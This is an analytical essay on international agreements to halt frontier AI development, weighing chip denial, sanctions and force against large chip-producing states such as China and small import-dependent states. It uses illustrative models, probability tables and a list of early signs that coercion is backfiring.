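The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. MIRI argues that building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks, with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent this. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. They would also monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

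Countries that stayed outside would face up to three kinds of pressure:

- **Denial of chips.** Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment for making advanced chips. If that was not enough, members could also stop them from renting chips or using AI models online.
- **Sanctions.** Members could restrict trade and assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
- **Force.** If a country seemed to be building superintelligence, members could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres as a last resort.

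Members that cheated would face sanctions and force too. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a member could leave with 12 months' notice, but the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI also proposes banning imports of their AI services and limiting their access to raw materials for AI hardware. Countries that joined would get supervised access to the coalition's chips, and poorer members would get help paying for monitoring.

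Other plans contain similar terms in less detail. In Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), members give one another technical support and use export controls to keep the best hardware from non-members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It concedes that such a regime would encourage outsiders to smuggle chips, find training methods that need fewer of them, and build their own supply chains.

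In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The plan relies mainly on mutual inspection. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029 and pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, while inspectors counted chips and audited data centres.

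Scher and colleagues cite Iran as a precedent for moving from sanctions to sabotage and air strikes. Iran's history only partly supports their plan, because Iran kept to limits on its nuclear programme only while it could expect sanctions relief.

### Slowing a rival or making it join

A government that refuses to sell chips may want to slow a rival down or make it join an agreement. Only the second aim requires the government to resume sales if the rival agrees, and a government that wants to stay ahead has good reason not to resume them.

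Both aims were part of the American debate in autumn 2026. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for cooperation with China while openly trying to widen the American lead.

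Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains the reasoning behind proposals like Amodei's. If the most advanced AI is dangerous enough to need limits on how fast it is developed, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Denying China chips would be a way to slow it down without its consent.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get China to agree to a mutual one.

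These two aims conflict. If Chinese leaders expect the chip controls to continue whatever they sign, the controls give them no reason to sign. But if Washington promises to lift the controls, it gives up some of the slowdown it wanted. The MIRI draft reduces this conflict by letting members buy chips and use them under supervision. It would also require any member that used force to state publicly what would make it stop. That requirement does not cover the sanctions that would usually come before force, when a clear promise of relief would be most useful.

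### Two kinds of target

The conditions that separated backfire from compliance in earlier cases predict different outcomes for a large state with its own chip industry and a small one that imports its chips. China is the obvious example of the first, whether it refuses to join an American-led agreement or leaves one. In the MIRI draft China is a founding member, so most of the pressure would fall on smaller countries. Some smaller countries, such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, import chips for large data centres.

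The table takes the conditions in order, starting with those that have the strongest evidence behind them.

| Condition | Large state with a chip industry | Small state dependent on imports |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how in the denied goods | Considerable, but weak in some key steps | Very little |
| Other suppliers | Few for the best chips, plus smuggling and rented chips | None if the US and China both enforce; otherwise China |
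| Popularity of the disputed policy | Unknown, perhaps high | Varies, often a minor issue |
| Stake for leaders | Very high | Low for most, very high for a few |
| State help for losers | Strong | Strong only in rich states |
| Expected future disputes | Many | Usually few |
| Credible relief | Doubtful | Fairly good |
| Expected duration | Long | Long, but few firms could use the time |
| Control of information | Strong in China | Varies |
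| Home market | Very large | Small |

The predictions below are judgements based on these conditions and on past success rates. The probability is how likely the outcome is, and the confidence is how much evidence supports that probability.

| Target | Outcome | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Sanctions speed up its own chip production | 90% | High |
| Large | Support for its leaders or its AI programme rises measurably | 50% | Low |
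| Large | It joins within three years, mainly because of sanctions | 10% | Moderate |
| Small | It makes competitive AI chips within five years | Under 5% | High |
| Small | It joins within three years if the US and China both enforce | 75% | Moderate |
| Small | It joins within three years if China stays out and sells it chips | 40% | Low |

Hufbauer and colleagues estimate that sanctions succeed 30% of the time when the demand is major, while Pape puts the overall success rate at 4%. For a demand that China give up frontier AI, the success rate should be toward the lower end of this rough range, because the concession would affect every later dispute with the United States and China has little reason to believe that sanctions relief would last.

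China can also retaliate. *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (The National Interest, 2025) argues that fear of trade disruption was already changing American chip policy. Rhodium Group expects the same concern to help keep Washington from fully committing to strict controls.

The 10% covers only the chance that sanctions lead China to join. China might still join if its leaders come to fear losing control of AI, or if the United States accepts the same limits. The 50% for a rally is little more than a guess, since nobody has measured how the Chinese public would react to a demand like this.

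**The small state.** Most small countries have no frontier AI programme, so they would give up little by joining and could keep using chips under supervision. Many would probably join before anyone threatened them. Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, suggests how this might work, since it required G42 to phase out its Chinese hardware within a set period (TBPN Digest (2025)). But G42 gave up a supplier in return for a valuable partnership, which is easier than giving up a national ambition under threat.

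Small importers could still resist if they thought the terms were unfair. An American rule from early 2025 would have sorted all countries into three groups and limited the largest chip purchases for most countries. The Trump administration moved to repeal it before it took effect (Carnegie Endowment (2025)). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might object to limits on their access to chips.

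Some governments might also join and then enforce the rules loosely. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. A country that earns money this way may not check its customers closely.

North Korea is the main counterexample to the prediction for small states. MIRI presents the treatment of North Korea as a model for dealing with countries that break a shared rule, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. A small state whose leaders thought superintelligence essential to their survival might also hold out.

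Such a state would have more trouble obtaining chips than North Korea had obtaining nuclear material. MIRI considers it virtually impossible for an outsider to make the most advanced AI hardware if China, the United States and their close allies all belong to the coalition. Denial could therefore stop a small state that sanctions failed to persuade, unless it already had a large stock of chips. Those chips would wear out and become obsolete, but perhaps too slowly to stop it.

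### How long the pressure lasts

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how import substitution and a rally effect shorten the time in which sanctions can work. Suppose sanctions cost the target 10 units a year at first, and refusing to join is worth 6 units a year to its leaders. Each year, substitution removes 20% of the remaining cost. After t years, the annual cost is

10 × 0.8^t

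The pressure exceeds the gain from refusing as long as this is above 6. The window closes when

t = log(6/10) / log(0.8) ≈ 2.3 years

The window is sensitive to each of the numbers:

| Cost removed each year | Value of refusing | Other change | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | None | 2.3 years |
| 10% | 6 | None | 4.8 years |
| 20% | 7 | A rally raises the value of refusing | 1.6 years |
| 20% | 6 | The target starts substituting a year before the sanctions | 1.3 years |

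In this example, a rally that raises the value of refusing by a sixth cuts the window by almost a third. A year's warning, which a threat can give the target, cuts it even more.

The window also assumes that leaders compare only this year's cost with this year's gain, rather than adding up costs and gains over several years. With the numbers in the first row, the total gain from refusing overtakes the total cost after about five years. A government that planned further ahead than that, and expected the sanctions to last, would refuse from the first day, even though the yearly cost would exceed the yearly gain for the first 2.3 years. A leader worried about surviving the next two years would give in.

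For chips, the cost may not fall steadily, or at all. Rhodium Group estimates that with strict enforcement the United States would have 12 times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms could use. If China expanded its chip production successfully, the gap would shrink to 5 times by 2030, a fall of about 25% a year, which is close to the faster rate in the example. If it did not, the gap would grow by about 12% a year, to 17 times. These estimates measure computing power rather than the cost to the country's leaders, but they show that foreign chips can improve faster than a target's replacements for them.

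### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

**Algorithms are hard to embargo.** Rhodesia's vehicles still needed fuel, but AI developers can use better methods to make up for missing chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years at that rate, a country with a fixed stock of chips could train a model that would once have needed 27 times as many. Better methods therefore weaken both denial and sanctions over time, and a chip shortage encourages research into them.

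A poor or isolated country might not keep up with that pace, because many of the improvements come from abroad. In Gan's model of a leading country and a follower six months behind, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops advancing, it also stops producing new ideas for the follower to copy. MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

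Expertise may be easier to restrict than algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and their draft would forbid members from helping with banned research anywhere. But visa bans could backfire by keeping the target's researchers at home.

**The sender may be halting its own AI development too.** The Western countries that sanctioned Russia did not have to give up anything comparable to Crimea. A coalition that limits its own AI development makes a fairer demand, and the target would not fall behind by joining. This should help compliance and might make a rally less likely.

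A halt by the sender also makes refusing more attractive, because a country that keeps going could take the lead. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. In Gan's model it takes 12 months, because the follower has less and less to copy as the gap closes. A sender that halted when it imposed sanctions might therefore lose its lead well before the 2.3-year window closed. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario, so they are not measurements, but the problem remains with somewhat longer leads. A sender can avoid it by making its own halt conditional on the target joining, as Goldstein and Salib's idea of a mutual deal implies.

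**A few companies and officials control frontier AI.** A sender can pressure them without harming the public, so a broad rally would be less likely and less important. But a government can also easily protect so few companies, as Russia protected sanctioned firms after 2014. On balance, this concentration of control probably makes coercion less likely to succeed against a rich state.

Persuasion may be easier over frontier AI than it was in Rhodesia. Hardly anything could have convinced white Rhodesian leaders that majority rule was in their interest, but a small group of officials could come to believe that superintelligence would escape their control. In the example, this belief would lower the value of refusing from 6, perhaps to below zero, in which case the target would join without sanctions. Scher and colleagues expect countries to join once they understand the risks better. Pressure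 could make persuasion harder, because a warning about AI is less convincing when it comes from a rival that is also withholding chips. The commerce ministry's reaction to Amodei's essay suggests that this is already happening.

**AI leads last months.** If a lead of six or twelve months is decisive, sanctions will usually be too slow to bring about compliance. Sanctions on Rhodesia took 14 years to contribute to a settlement, and even Iran's 2015 agreement came more than three years after the harshest measures began. Denying the target chips suits this timescale better because it takes effect once the target needs new ones.

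Import substitution is slow too. A chip factory takes years to build, so new production might arrive too late to affect a short race. Import substitution matters much more to a halt of the kind Scher and colleagues want, which could last decades, long enough for the outsider to build a complete supply chain.

Even a country that has joined becomes harder to hold to the agreement as its stock of chips grows. In Gan's main example, a follower that secretly resumed development two years into a pause would catch up with the leader in under 6 months, compared with 12 months if it did so at the start. The deal stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. Halving that cost would keep the deal worthwhile for nearly 32 months, still far short of the five-year pause in Plan A. These results depend on assumed costs and benefits for each country, but they suggest that a coalition would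 need more than one successful round of pressure.

### Early signs of backfire

An observer could look for backfire before its full effects appeared. Each sign below also has a more innocent explanation.

| Early sign | What it might mean | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The government blocks foreign chips that companies may still buy | It is protecting domestic chipmakers | Security concerns or bargaining |
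| Output of restricted chips grows faster than that of similar unrestricted ones | Sanctions are causing import substitution | Subsidies that favour those chips |
| Developers train their best models entirely on domestic chips | The sender is losing its leverage | A costly demonstration with state support |
| Researchers find ways to train with far fewer chips | The shortage is redirecting research | Ordinary competition to cut costs |
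| Experts working abroad return home | The target is gaining skills | Better pay or tighter immigration rules |
| Leaders call AI a matter of national survival | A concession is becoming harder to make | Posturing before negotiations |
| More people support a national AI programme even after hearing what it costs | A rally effect | A recent technical success |
| Chipmakers lobby against a deal that would let imports back in | Sanctions have created a group that profits from them | Ordinary lobbying for protection |
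| Members of the coalition ask for more exemptions | The target is finding other suppliers | Badly drafted rules |

Some of these signs are already visible in China. According to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), Chinese authorities were limiting purchases of permitted American chips and reportedly planned to exclude them from subsidy programmes. In the Chinese response to Amodei, the researcher Liu Shaoshan argued that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure". One researcher's remark is weak evidence, but the same language in a five-year plan or a leader's speech would be stronger evidence.

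For an agreement to limit frontier AI, the size of the target's training runs would be the most direct sign of whether sanctions had worked. If the runs grew faster after the sanctions than the target's earlier spending and construction plans implied, the sanctions would probably have backfired, whatever happened to chip production or public opinion. An observer would need to record those plans before the first threat, because a government that expects sanctions may start changing them immediately.
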